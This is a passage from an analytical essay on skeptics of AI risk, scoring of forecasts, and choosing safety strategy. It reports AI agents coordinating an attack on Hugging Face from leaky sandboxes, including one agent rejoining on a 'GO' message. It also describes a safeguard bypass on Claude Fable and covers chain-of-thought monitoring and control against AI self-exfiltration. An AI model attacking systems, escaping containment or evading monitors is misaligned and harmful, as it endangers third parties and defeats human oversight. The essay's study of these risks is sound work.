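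LeCun's view of the year's incidents has the same weakness. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what people asked and that the sandboxes meant to isolate them were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents "totally preventable", and he may be right. But he also says many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and if so, they may well fail to prevent the next one.

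Other skeptics focus on the people who give the warnings. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote in 2023 that "AI doomerism" is a kind of hype, because software that could take over the world must be impressive. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* replies that an employee who attacks his company while resigning, as Jacob Coxon did, isn't advertising it. If the warnings are marketing, they aren't winning over the public. In a Pew poll the article cites, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026.

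Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. He called the young employees who resign over it naive and said that many of them aren't really engineers. That may be true of some of them, but a warning can be correct even if the people who give it are naive or a company profits from it.

A White House adviser took up the argument in August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to widespread disappointment. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then special adviser for AI and crypto, posted a long statement on X. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the full text, which begins "The Doomer narratives were wrong".

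Sacks saw a group of models with similar scores, whose developers kept overtaking one another, rather than a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model improves itself, leaves the others behind and becomes a godlike superintelligence. He added that people still had to give the models their goals, prompt them heavily and check their work, though he allowed that all this "could change". His colleague Sriram Krishnan was more definite, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) describes Krishnan as a leading figure in drafting policy on advanced technology.

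Sacks was right about the competition, which was still close in November 2026. His second premise, that a catastrophe needs one dominant model, is weak. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company with close rivals, and that competition did not prevent the attack.

Most of the forecasts Krishnan dismissed were for 2027 or later, so it was too early to call them wrong. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned at the time that policymakers would conclude from one clumsy launch that AI was slowing down, even though its capabilities were still advancing quickly.

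### Skeptics who still see danger

Marcus largely accepts the first premise but rejects the second, because he thinks mediocre AI can do enormous damage. In his 2023 slides, *A very very brief history of AI so far*, he described a "bleak future" for the decade in which researchers got stuck on LLMs and never invented anything more reliable, and AI weapons killed large numbers of people from 2027 on. Getting stuck on LLMs, which is reassuring under the skeptical argument, was part of what went wrong in his scenario.

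Even Marcus sometimes sounds as if he accepts the argument. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone. When one of its creators pushed back his own forecast, Marcus told readers in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that they could "rest more easily". That is reasonable advice about this scenario, but the disasters in Marcus's slides didn't depend on AGI.

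The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have an even lower opinion of LLMs as minds. They compare an LLM to the singers of oral epics, who put together each performance from a stock of heroes, fights and phrases. An LLM's stock is nearly everything people have written down, and an LLM agent uses that stock to continue a story in which the agent is a character.

Farrell and Shalizi find this more worrying than comforting. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent apparently stopped after recognising what it was taking part in. It joined in again when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and wrote in its log, "Wow crucial. GO authorisation arrived!" On their account, the message simply moved the agent into a different story. If they are right, a system can do serious harm without being smarter than people or even having settled goals, so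 the second premise is false for that kind of harm.

Someone can also accept that AGI is some way off and draw the opposite practical conclusion. An article in Lawfare argues that AGI is unlikely by 2027 and that a decade until AGI would mean a decade of progress on safety. But that progress will happen only if people work on safety during the decade instead of putting it off.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

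Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a quite different argument from the skeptics they are often grouped with. In an essay that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises, the two computer scientists compare AI to electricity. They expect AI to have large effects but reject utopian and dystopian accounts that treat it as a separate species.

They expect slow change mainly because an invention has to go through several stages before it affects society. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these stages with programming. Researchers develop a method, such as the LLM. Companies build a product around it, such as a code editor with AI. Some people then use the product to make simple apps, and much later everyone may have software made just for them. Each stage has its own obstacles, and a better model removes only some of them. American air traffic control, for example,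 still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although better technology has existed for decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect slow timelines "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because effects on society will be gradual even if capabilities improve quickly. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5. If a disappointing model made someone more sympathetic to their view, they write, that person may not have understood it. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone less sympathetic.

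The failed predictions of critics such as Marcus hardly affect Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which rests on obstacles outside the AI system. Even if networks solved every problem on every benchmark, hospitals would still have to change their procedures, train their staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, since a better design doesn't remove those obstacles.

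They make a separate argument about safety. They write that people can control AI without first giving it the right values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to absorb unforeseen harms. As they point out, someone could accept their claims about the economy and reject their safety argument.

The incidents of 2026 count against the safety argument more than the economic one. Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them. If running so many agents at once already counts as deployment, the distinction gives less time to react than the essay suggests. Slow adoption is also mainly a feature of careful institutions such as hospitals, which may take ten years to adopt a system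 that a criminal can use the day it comes out.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that adoption is slow and that AI is less reliable than benchmarks suggest, but denies that this makes the eventual impact small. If the reply is right, the essay gives a reason to expect a later impact but doesn't show how large it will be.

### What the critics got wrong, and what they got right

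The critics' record on specific tasks is poor. When GPT-3 was current, one critic wrote that he hadn't found a language model that could reliably say what "it" means in "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell". A reader tried both on GPT-3, which answered correctly ten times out of ten. The critic then set a small logic puzzle about a moon made of green cheese, which GPT-3 could solve only about half the time even with careful prompting. Claude has since helped with the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In his 2023 slides, Marcus listed arithmetic among the things AI struggled with and said LLMs couldn't consult reliable sources such as Wikipedia, which agents now do routinely. In 2024 LeCun contrasted AI with a cat, which can plan and remember. In Seoul he still said AI mostly reproduces what people already know, but made an exception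 for mathematics and software.

The critics can reply that networks overcame several of these limits with help from other software. An agent looks something up by calling a search program and checks a proof by calling Lean. Marcus had long said that networks would need other kinds of software, so when a model overcomes a limit by using tools, that counts against one of his predictions and for another. How much the second prediction should count depends on one's view of the dispute over Claude Code. Networks have also remained unreliable, as he predicted.

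### How much a failed prediction should count

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a poor record should change someone's mind. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that there is a hard ceiling, meaning that networks like today's can never do X. A skeptic then predicts that no network will manage a certain task by a certain date, and one does.

Such a prediction can fail even if the ceiling exists, because the skeptic may have put it too low. Suppose this happens 30% of the time. If there is no ceiling, suppose the prediction fails 70% of the time. (These numbers are invented, like the starting 50%.) The chance that the ceiling is real, given one failure, is

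(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.30

After three independent failures, it is

(0.5 × 0.3³) / (0.5 × 0.3³ + 0.5 × 0.7³) ≈ 0.07

Three failures come close to ruling out a ceiling only if they are independent, and predictions about AI seldom are. Suppose a skeptic says that networks won't do long arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or find errors in programs. Then companies train models to reason step by step, and all three predictions fail in the same year. We have learned mainly that one method works, so we should update about once, which lowers the probability of a ceiling to 30%. In most real cases the right probability is between 7% and 30%.

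It also matters which predictions we count. With these numbers, a correct prediction is as strong evidence as a failed one, so a skeptic with three successes and three failures, all independent, leaves us at 50%, where we started. Counting only the failures would give a much lower figure.

Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if there is no ceiling, as the skeptical argument says, and that without a ceiling its chance is 10%. The total risk starts at 0.5 × 10%, or 5%. Three independent failures raise it to 0.93 × 10%, or about 9%. If the three failures count as one, it rises only to 7%.

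| Independent failures | Chance that the ceiling is real | Total risk if catastrophe given the capability is 1% | Total risk if it is 10% | Total risk if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.7% | 7% | 35% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.8% | 8% | 42% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.9% | 9% | 46% |

The rows differ much less than the columns. Even if the critics had always been wrong, the total would at most double, because we started with a 50% chance that there is no ceiling. But two people who agree about the critics' record can still put the risk at 0.9% and 46%.

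The record can't settle that larger disagreement, because it bears only on the first premise. When a model wins a mathematics competition, we learn something about what networks can do, but almost nothing about whether a system capable of X would cause a catastrophe. We would also need to know how such systems behave when nobody is watching, and whether companies can contain them. The attack on Hugging Face is unusual because it showed both what the agents could do and that they would do it.

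The calculation also assumes the second premise. Even if the ceiling is real, there might be a 2% chance of catastrophe, for instance because criminals use large groups of mediocre agents to attack water systems. The total would then start at 6% and rise to about 9.4% after three independent failures. The critics' record makes less difference to the estimates of people who worry more about mediocre AI.

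The same three failures would matter much more for someone who began with 90% confidence in the ceiling. Their confidence would fall to about 41%, and their estimate of the total risk would rise from 1% to about 6%. So the record should most change the views of people who were once very sure that networks would stall and were reassured by that belief.

### When forecasters kept score

Pundits' predictions are hard to count fairly because someone has to decide which ones to include. A forecasting tournament avoids this by fixing the questions in advance and asking everyone for probabilities. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published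 the full results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Four of the results concerned AI. Three were benchmark scores: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely.

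| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These forecasters had incentives to be accurate and weren't critics of neural networks defending a theory, but they still underestimated AI, the superforecasters badly. Marcus and LeCun were therefore among many who underestimated it.

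The table also shows that the strength of the evidence depends on whether the failures are independent. If we treat the four outcomes as separate tests and multiply the probabilities, the outcomes favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If all four happened because of the same unexpected progress in LLMs, they amount to a single test, and the averages favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

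Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. For example, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The institute's researchers found that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, so the result doesn't show that trends are always the best guide to AI.

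The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to learn whose views on the long-term risks deserved more trust. For example, if the people who were right about 2024 were also more worried about 2100, that would be a reason to worry. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

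This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it fits the arithmetic above, in which a record on capabilities is little evidence about danger. It isn't strong evidence, though, because a forecaster's accuracy score covers hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and someone can be good at forecasting those without understanding AI. With only a few AI questions, the institute couldn't have detected a modest link between being right about AI and being worried about it. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

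Skill in forecasting technology may not even carry over to forecasting its effects on society. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, predicted in 2021 what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about its social effects were mostly wrong in direction, as he has conceded. They also saw little sign, as of 2025, that AI was being used to manipulate elections, which many people had expected. Few had predicted that flattering chatbots would harm some users' mental health.

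### AGI by 2025, and driverless cars

If failed predictions count against skeptics, they should also count against the people who said AGI was about to arrive. Marcus's slides quote Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) collects newer examples. Sam Altman said in late 2024 that AGI might come in 2025, but by the summer of 2025 he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said AGI might come as soon as 2025 or 2026.

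Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months was a clearer miss. His mistake may have been more about how quickly programmers would adopt the models than about what the models could do. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of delay in adoption.

These failures are good reasons to trust the forecasters less, especially when they run companies that need investors. They are much weaker evidence that AGI is far off. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. Even if it is going to arrive by then, there might be a 95% chance that it wouldn't have come by the end of 2025. Its failure to appear that year should then lower the 50% only to about 49%:

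(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

An absurdly early forecast is bound to fail whether AGI is ten years away or a hundred, so we can't use its failure to tell which. The same applies to Krishnan's remark about GPT-5. Few serious forecasters had expected AGI by 2025, so the update is smaller than if most had. One *AI 2027* co-author's change of date is more informative, because he had a detailed model and changed it in response to evidence. But it is one person's forecast, and he moved it by years rather than decades.

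Driverless cars are the skeptics' favorite example. Companies promised them for years, but Marcus's slides note that by the end of 2022 they had scaled those promises back and the developer Argo had closed. The skeptics were right that an impressive demonstration didn't mean a car could handle every street, and getting from one to the other took far longer than promised. AGI could be delayed in the same way, particularly if it is defined as dependable performance in unfamiliar situations.

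But driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Anyone who concluded in 2022 that the technology would never work made the opposite mistake, and a city that put off writing rules for these cars would have had less time than it thought. Promised dates tend to be too early, but that doesn't mean we can ignore what was promised.

The comparison with driverless cars is also weaker for risk than for timelines. A driverless taxi company has to handle nearly every situation safely before it can sell rides, so one rare failure can delay the whole business. An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, so unreliability would hold back a dangerous agent much less than it held back driverless cars.

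### Vague predictions and moving goalposts

A critic could object that most predictions on both sides are too vague to score fairly. Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall could mean that progress would stop, that it would slow down, or that networks would stay unreliable. The first turned out to be false and the third mostly true. Altman's statement that AGI might come in 2025 can't be proved wrong, because it allows for AGI not coming that year.

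By Bayes' rule, if a prediction is so vague that people would call it a failure 50% of the time whether or not there is a ceiling, its failure shouldn't change anyone's mind. Deciding afterwards what a vague prediction meant lets people reach whatever answer they wanted. A fair score therefore has to leave out many famous statements and rely more on the tournament, where nobody could reinterpret the questions later.

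Undated predictions create another imbalance. "Networks will never do this" can be proven wrong at any time but can never be proven right. "AGI by 2025" can fail only once, at the deadline, when the failure is obvious to everyone. If we count only failures, a skeptic who says "never" about a hundred tasks will look worse every year, even if networks still can't do half of them. Counting the tasks that networks can't yet do helps, but only if somebody wrote down the whole list beforehand.

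Both sides also change their criteria after the fact. When a network passes a test, critics often say that the test never measured intelligence. They are sometimes right, because a test can turn out to have a shortcut. Companies do the same with AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but Altman stopped finding the term useful as the dates he had forecast approached. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that Altman backed away from the term to avoid regulation. That is a guess about Altman's motives, but the choice of definition clearly affects how his forecast is scored. It was nearly correct by Jensen Huang's loose definition of AGI and nowhere close by Marcus's strict one.

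In 2024, LeCun explained his lack of concern partly by saying that AI couldn't plan or remember. The joint planning behind the Hugging Face attack has since undercut that reason, but his concern is still zero. His other reasons, such as gradual progress and good engineering, may be enough on their own, in which case he could drop the claim about planning and memory. If he does rely on that claim, his concern should have risen at least a little as it weakened.

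The last objection is that a person's record isn't an argument. Someone who wrongly predicted that AI would never win a mathematics medal may still have a sound point about why a proof can't cover everything an agent does. If we can check the point ourselves, we should do that and ignore who made it. Records are most useful when we can't check, such as when an expert relies on intuition that nobody else can inspect. Many claims that AI will soon stall or take off rest on such intuition. The claim that a catastrophe would need AGI is easier to examine, because anyone can look for a way that a system short of AGI could kill a great many people.

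A few current predictions are specific enough to test. Marcus says that AGI won't arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like" it did then. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Whether the predictions about AGI and 2027 turn out to be right depends a good deal on who judges them, but a tournament with a few hundred questions could settle the one about forecasting. The prediction about persuasion bears most directly on danger, because an AI that people can't resist could get them to do things it has no tools to do itself.

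## Choosing a safety strategy without knowing who is right

Marcus's prediction about AGI could fail before January 2029 but can't be confirmed until then, and governments, companies and funders have to make decisions sooner. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that AI able to do all remote work, or even to overthrow governments, might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also might not. People who disagree about how likely that is may still agree on what to do, because some measures are worth taking whoever is right and others are worth taking as insurance.

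### Six measures in two cases

In the first case below, the strong version of the critique is right, and AGI won't arrive until someone finds a way to build structured models of the world. In the second, the critique is wrong, and networks with ordinary tools could reach AGI within a few years.

| Measure | If the critique is right | If the critique is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review before release | Catches unreliable products, but delays good ones too | Keeps some dangerous models from customers, but not from the company that built them |
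| Recall of open-ended agents, or limits on them | Prevents accidents and misuse; customers lose a useful product | Keeps capable agents off the market, but does little about agents inside AI companies |
| Pause in frontier training | Delays better products and prevents little, though it may free money for other methods | Gives people time to make the first AGI safe, if competitors pause too |
| Research on aligning LLMs | Makes today's products safer, but some of it becomes obsolete | Essential, because the first AGI would be built around a similar network |
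| Research on verifiable architectures | Could make AGI easier to check, and could also bring it sooner | Probably too late for the first AGI, except for guards and checkers around LLMs |
| Slow building of institutions | They have time to mature | They may be unfinished when people need them |

Independent review has supporters on both sides. According to Assodigitale's *Gary Marcus*, Marcus told an assembly at the Vatican in 2026 that he agreed with Demis Hassabis about testing advanced models before release. But he thinks companies shouldn't set the safety thresholds themselves, and wants independent scientists, political institutions and civil society to help decide. Some American states are moving in this direction. Zvi's *AI #170* reports that in May Illinois passed SB 315, a bill that resembles the AI laws of California and New York but adds outside audits.

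A review before release comes too late if a model does harm while its developer is still testing it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay in Asterisk, proposes as a partial solution that independent auditors evaluate systems during training as well as at the end. Its writers include Daniel Kokotajlo and two other creators of *AI 2027*, along with Narayanan and Kapoor.

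The closest thing to a recall so far came in June 2026, when the White House used export controls to force Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. According to Zvi's critical account in *AI #173*, the government had learned that an attacker could get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to fix some code, then working out the original weakness from the repair. The administration said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed this problem, and both models were still offline a week later. Zvi considers such a fix impossible, because a model has to understand weaknesses to write secure code. If he is right, no company could meet the government's condition. Marcus's recall would need a condition that developers can meet and outsiders can test.

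*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes the longest pause under discussion. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement by AI, each can verify that the other complies, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work on alignment. Thomas Larsen, who worked on both scenarios, told Axios that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, July 2026).

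In the scenario, economic growth still roughly doubles every year, so the slowdown doesn't make people poor. If the strong claim is right, there will be no such growth, with or without a deal, and the two countries will spend years verifying a ban on something neither can do. If François Chollet is right that LLMs take funding away from other approaches, a pause might even make AGI arrive sooner.

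Institutions are the slowest of the six measures to produce results, but in 2026 US officials had to act without established rules. In the spring, before the June shutdown, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that officials had no specific authority to block a release and no threshold for when to do so. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Researchers had proposed rules for years, but legislators hadn't acted on them in time.

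Other institutions would take even longer to build. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a society in which people keep meaningful control while living alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build one. A government that waited for proof that AGI was close would have little time to achieve either.

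### When precaution is worth its price

A precaution that helps only if the critique is wrong works like insurance. Let *p* be someone's confidence that the critique is right, *c* the cost of the precaution, and *L* the loss they should expect without it if the critique is wrong. They pay *c* in both cases and save *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so the precaution is worth buying when

(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L

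If taking the precaution means losing 2 and the loss it would prevent is 20, the threshold is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. Someone who is 80% confident in the critique should expect to lose 0.2 × 20 = 4 without the precaution, so it is worth taking. Someone who is 95% confident should expect to lose only 1, so it isn't. Both numbers must be in the same units, such as dollars or lives.

A person can therefore be fairly sure that LLMs will never become AGI and still have good reason to support precautions in case they do.

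So far the precaution always works. If it works only with probability *e*, the threshold falls to 1 − *c*/(*eL*). The table keeps the cost at 2 and shows how confident someone would have to be in the critique before the precaution stopped being worthwhile. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Expected loss without the precaution, if the critique is wrong | Precaution always works | Works half the time | Works one time in ten |
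|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 20% | Never worthwhile |
| 20 | 90% | 80% | Never worthwhile |
| 100 | 98% | 96% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98% |

When the loss is 1,000, even a precaution that usually fails is worth taking for almost everyone. This makes the rule easy to abuse, because a large enough loss can seem to justify any measure. Anyone who cites an enormous loss still has to show that the measure would make a catastrophe less likely, because *e* can be negative. For example, if one country paused and a less careful one took the lead, the pause might make a catastrophe more likely. In that case, a larger loss would strengthen the case against pausing.

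The parties mostly disagree about these inputs. The expected loss is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its size. Suppose two people agree that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200, but one gives it a 1% chance if the critique is wrong and the other gives it 50%. Their expected losses are 2 and 100. For a precaution that costs 2 and always works, their thresholds are 0% and 98%, so they will disagree about it even if they have the same confidence in the critique, as long as that confidence is between those two figures. Yann LeCun, who is not concerned about extinction, is close to the first person. Larsen, who told Axios that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo", is closer to the second.

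They may also agree about the danger but disagree about whether a pause would work. Zvi suggests in *AI #195* that people ask whether they would ideally want a pause before asking how to bring one about. This order is useful because someone who thinks a pause is impossible may otherwise conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

The cost of a pause depends on how long it lasts. At 2 a year, it reaches 20 after ten years, as much as the loss the pause was supposed to prevent. A pause would be most useful just before AGI arrives, but nobody knows when that will be. An office that audits AI companies costs much less each year, so a government can afford to keep it running through a long wait.

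The rule also needs another term for measures that help when the critique is right. Let *M* be the expected loss from mediocre but widely used AI in that case. A measure that works equally well in both cases is worthwhile when

e[(1 − p)L + pM] > c

Suppose a recall of agents costs 2 and works half the time, and that *L* is 20 and *M* is 5. Even someone certain of the critique should expect the recall to save 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than it costs, so the recall is worthwhile at any level of confidence in the critique. In the same way, Marcus's confidence that LLMs won't become AGI gives him no reason to oppose a recall, though it would weaken the case for a pause aimed only at AGI.

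Some policy groups look for measures like this. *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, recommends steps meant to protect Europe's prosperity and democratic values "regardless of which AI future ultimately unfolds". One is to set up joint programmes with other countries in areas such as climate, health and agriculture. CFG thinks Europe could host trusted infrastructure and set safety standards for these programmes, partly because Europe is outside the direct competition between the US and China.

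### Whether to plan for an early arrival or a late one

Funders and researchers face a related choice, since they can't prepare equally well for AGI in 2027 and in 2045. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued for preparing early in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He thought it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and said that even people who expect a later date should give this at least a 10% chance. He wrote that with so much at stake, a 10% chance is enough to require a plan, and he considered the published plans inadequate.

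Hobbhahn deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. The company developing the AI would accept a delay of no more than three months, researchers would make no major breakthroughs in safety, and governments would pass no important new laws. He also assumed that AI would still be built on today's methods. He then set two minimum goals. The first is that nobody can steal the AI and it cannot copy itself out of the company. The second is that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not secretly working against its developers. If both goals were met, the company could use that AI to do perhaps a century's worth of human safety research in under a year.

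A commenter on the post objected that it left out governments. A plan that relied on them would focus on oversight, security and slowing the race between companies. The US government did step in during 2026, which gives the objection some support, but its handling of Mythos and Fable suggests that Hobbhahn was right not to count on it.

Another reason to work on short timelines is that few people are doing so. In a reply to an essay by Toby Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter adds that it is easier to target work at a world that has hardly changed, and that work can reduce risk more in a riskier world. The commenter gave AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thought that work for short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work for long timelines is less useful if AGI comes early.

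The research organisation Forethought disputes part of this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which compares worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The value of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Both factors depend on when AI research is automated.

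Two people at Forethought estimated the second factor separately. Both estimated that a future without a takeover would be better if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, one by about 30% and the other by about 50%. They think that if automation came in 2027, progress would be so fast that a few people could seize control of almost everything. Both gave 2045 a lower value than 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. So early work would be worth more only if someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world could reduce it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

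Experienced researchers who can start immediately might well manage that. Funders probably couldn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully within a year or two. They could also let their resources grow. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible, at 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by 2.6 to 9.3 over ten years.

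These estimates are fragile. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, describes many of the inputs as guesses, and admits that it might have ranked the dates differently on another day. People who don't share its view of which government should lead would also get different answers.

Anyone using these figures still has to weight them by the probability of each date. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk by 2 points in the 2027 world or by 1 point in the 2035 world, and that success is worth 1.4 times as much in 2035. If the two dates are equally likely, early work is worth more, by 2 to 1.4. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely, late work is worth more, by 2.8 to 2. The symbolic critique should affect the decision through these probabilities. Someone who accepts the strong claim should give more weight to later dates, which may change what they work on without making the work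 less important.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Ord argues against choosing between short and long timelines, because experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, has a wide range. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance of such AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore a 65% chance that the AI arrives at another time.

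Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If experts gave a 20% chance of an eruption next year, the mayor couldn't responsibly assume there would be none just because that was likelier. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, because certainty will probably come too late for anyone to do much. In August 2026, Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median was still 2038, but that he couldn't rule out nine months.

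But he also defends slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain to arrive later. He applies the same reasoning to new research fields, movements and careers in government. He thinks most of the world prepares too little for transformative AI to arrive early, and that AI safety specialists may prepare too little for it to arrive late.

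Ord acknowledges that the 80% is only part of the calculation. A year of work on a neglected problem may achieve more now than later, when more people work on it, and sometimes this matters more than the chance of being too late. Another reader of his essay doubted that specialists prepare enough even for an early arrival of AGI. He wrote that many study problems other than alignment without asking how anyone could solve them in a few years, and that too few try to delay AGI. He thought a pause was the best answer if timelines were short.

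Better forecasts would help settle only some of these disputes. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* argues that even much greater certainty about when AGI will arrive would bring fewer benefits than people suppose. This is most plausible for measures that are useful whether AGI comes early or late. For example, a legislature can require companies to report break-ins by their AI agents without knowing what year AGI will arrive.

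### What survives a change of method

If another method replaces LLMs, some current research will stop being useful. How much depends on which version of the critique is right. Under the middle claim, an LLM remains part of the system that reaches AGI, so nearly all research on LLMs stays useful. Even under the strong claim, Marcus's hybrids would contain neural networks, so some methods for studying networks should carry over. The loss would be greatest if the new system learned and reasoned in a completely different way, as Steven Byrnes expects.

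The written chain of thought might be the most valuable thing lost, since a system that didn't reason in written language would have no such text to monitor. Hobbhahn considers this text so useful for monitoring that he would let AI cost twice as much in ordinary uses, and up to five times as much in high-stakes ones, to keep the text readable and honest. Ord told Wiblin that research which made AI more capable by making its reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done. A catalogue of what each neuron in one LLM responds to would also be useless for a different system, although a hybrid might have readable rules instead.

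Evaluation would mostly still work, as long as it tests what a system does. A test of whether an agent spends money without permission works equally well on a neural network and a symbolic planner. Hobbhahn's other main line of defence is control, which means assuming that an AI may be working against its developers and limiting the damage it can do. Some control methods use one LLM to monitor another and would need changes, but a permission check that blocks payments above 500 would not, because it doesn't depend on how the agent works internally.

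Specifications should remain fully useful whoever is right, and they become more valuable if the critique is right. Someone who works out exactly what a hospital's AI must never do can use the result to test an LLM today and to prove properties of a more readable system later. Incident reports also remain useful. The record of how long OpenAI took to notice its agents' behaviour is evidence of how companies supervise AI, which would still matter if the next agents worked differently.

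Whether a law still works after AI methods change depends on how legislators write it. A rule for any system that can break into computers without help would cover a new method, but a rule that applies only above a certain amount of training computation would miss a method that needed much less. A limit on perplexity couldn't be applied to a system that doesn't predict text.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a piece of research is worth 1 if LLM-like networks lead to AGI and *s* if something else replaces them. For someone who is 80% sure of the strong claim and assumes it means replacement, the research is worth 0.2 + 0.8*s*. If only a tenth of its value would survive, as might be true of a catalogue of neurons, it is worth 0.28. If nine-tenths would survive, as might be true of incident reporting, it is worth 0.92. For someone who is only 20% sure, the two values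 are 0.82 and 0.98, so they have much less reason to prefer one over the other. (The calculation leaves out the benefit to people who use LLMs in the meantime.)

Researchers can also apply their experience to other kinds of AI. Forethought points out that work aimed at short timelines builds a community that can turn to other problems if AGI comes later. Someone who has spent five years looking for deception in LLMs has learned how easily a test can mislead, and that knowledge would be useful with any system capable of deception.

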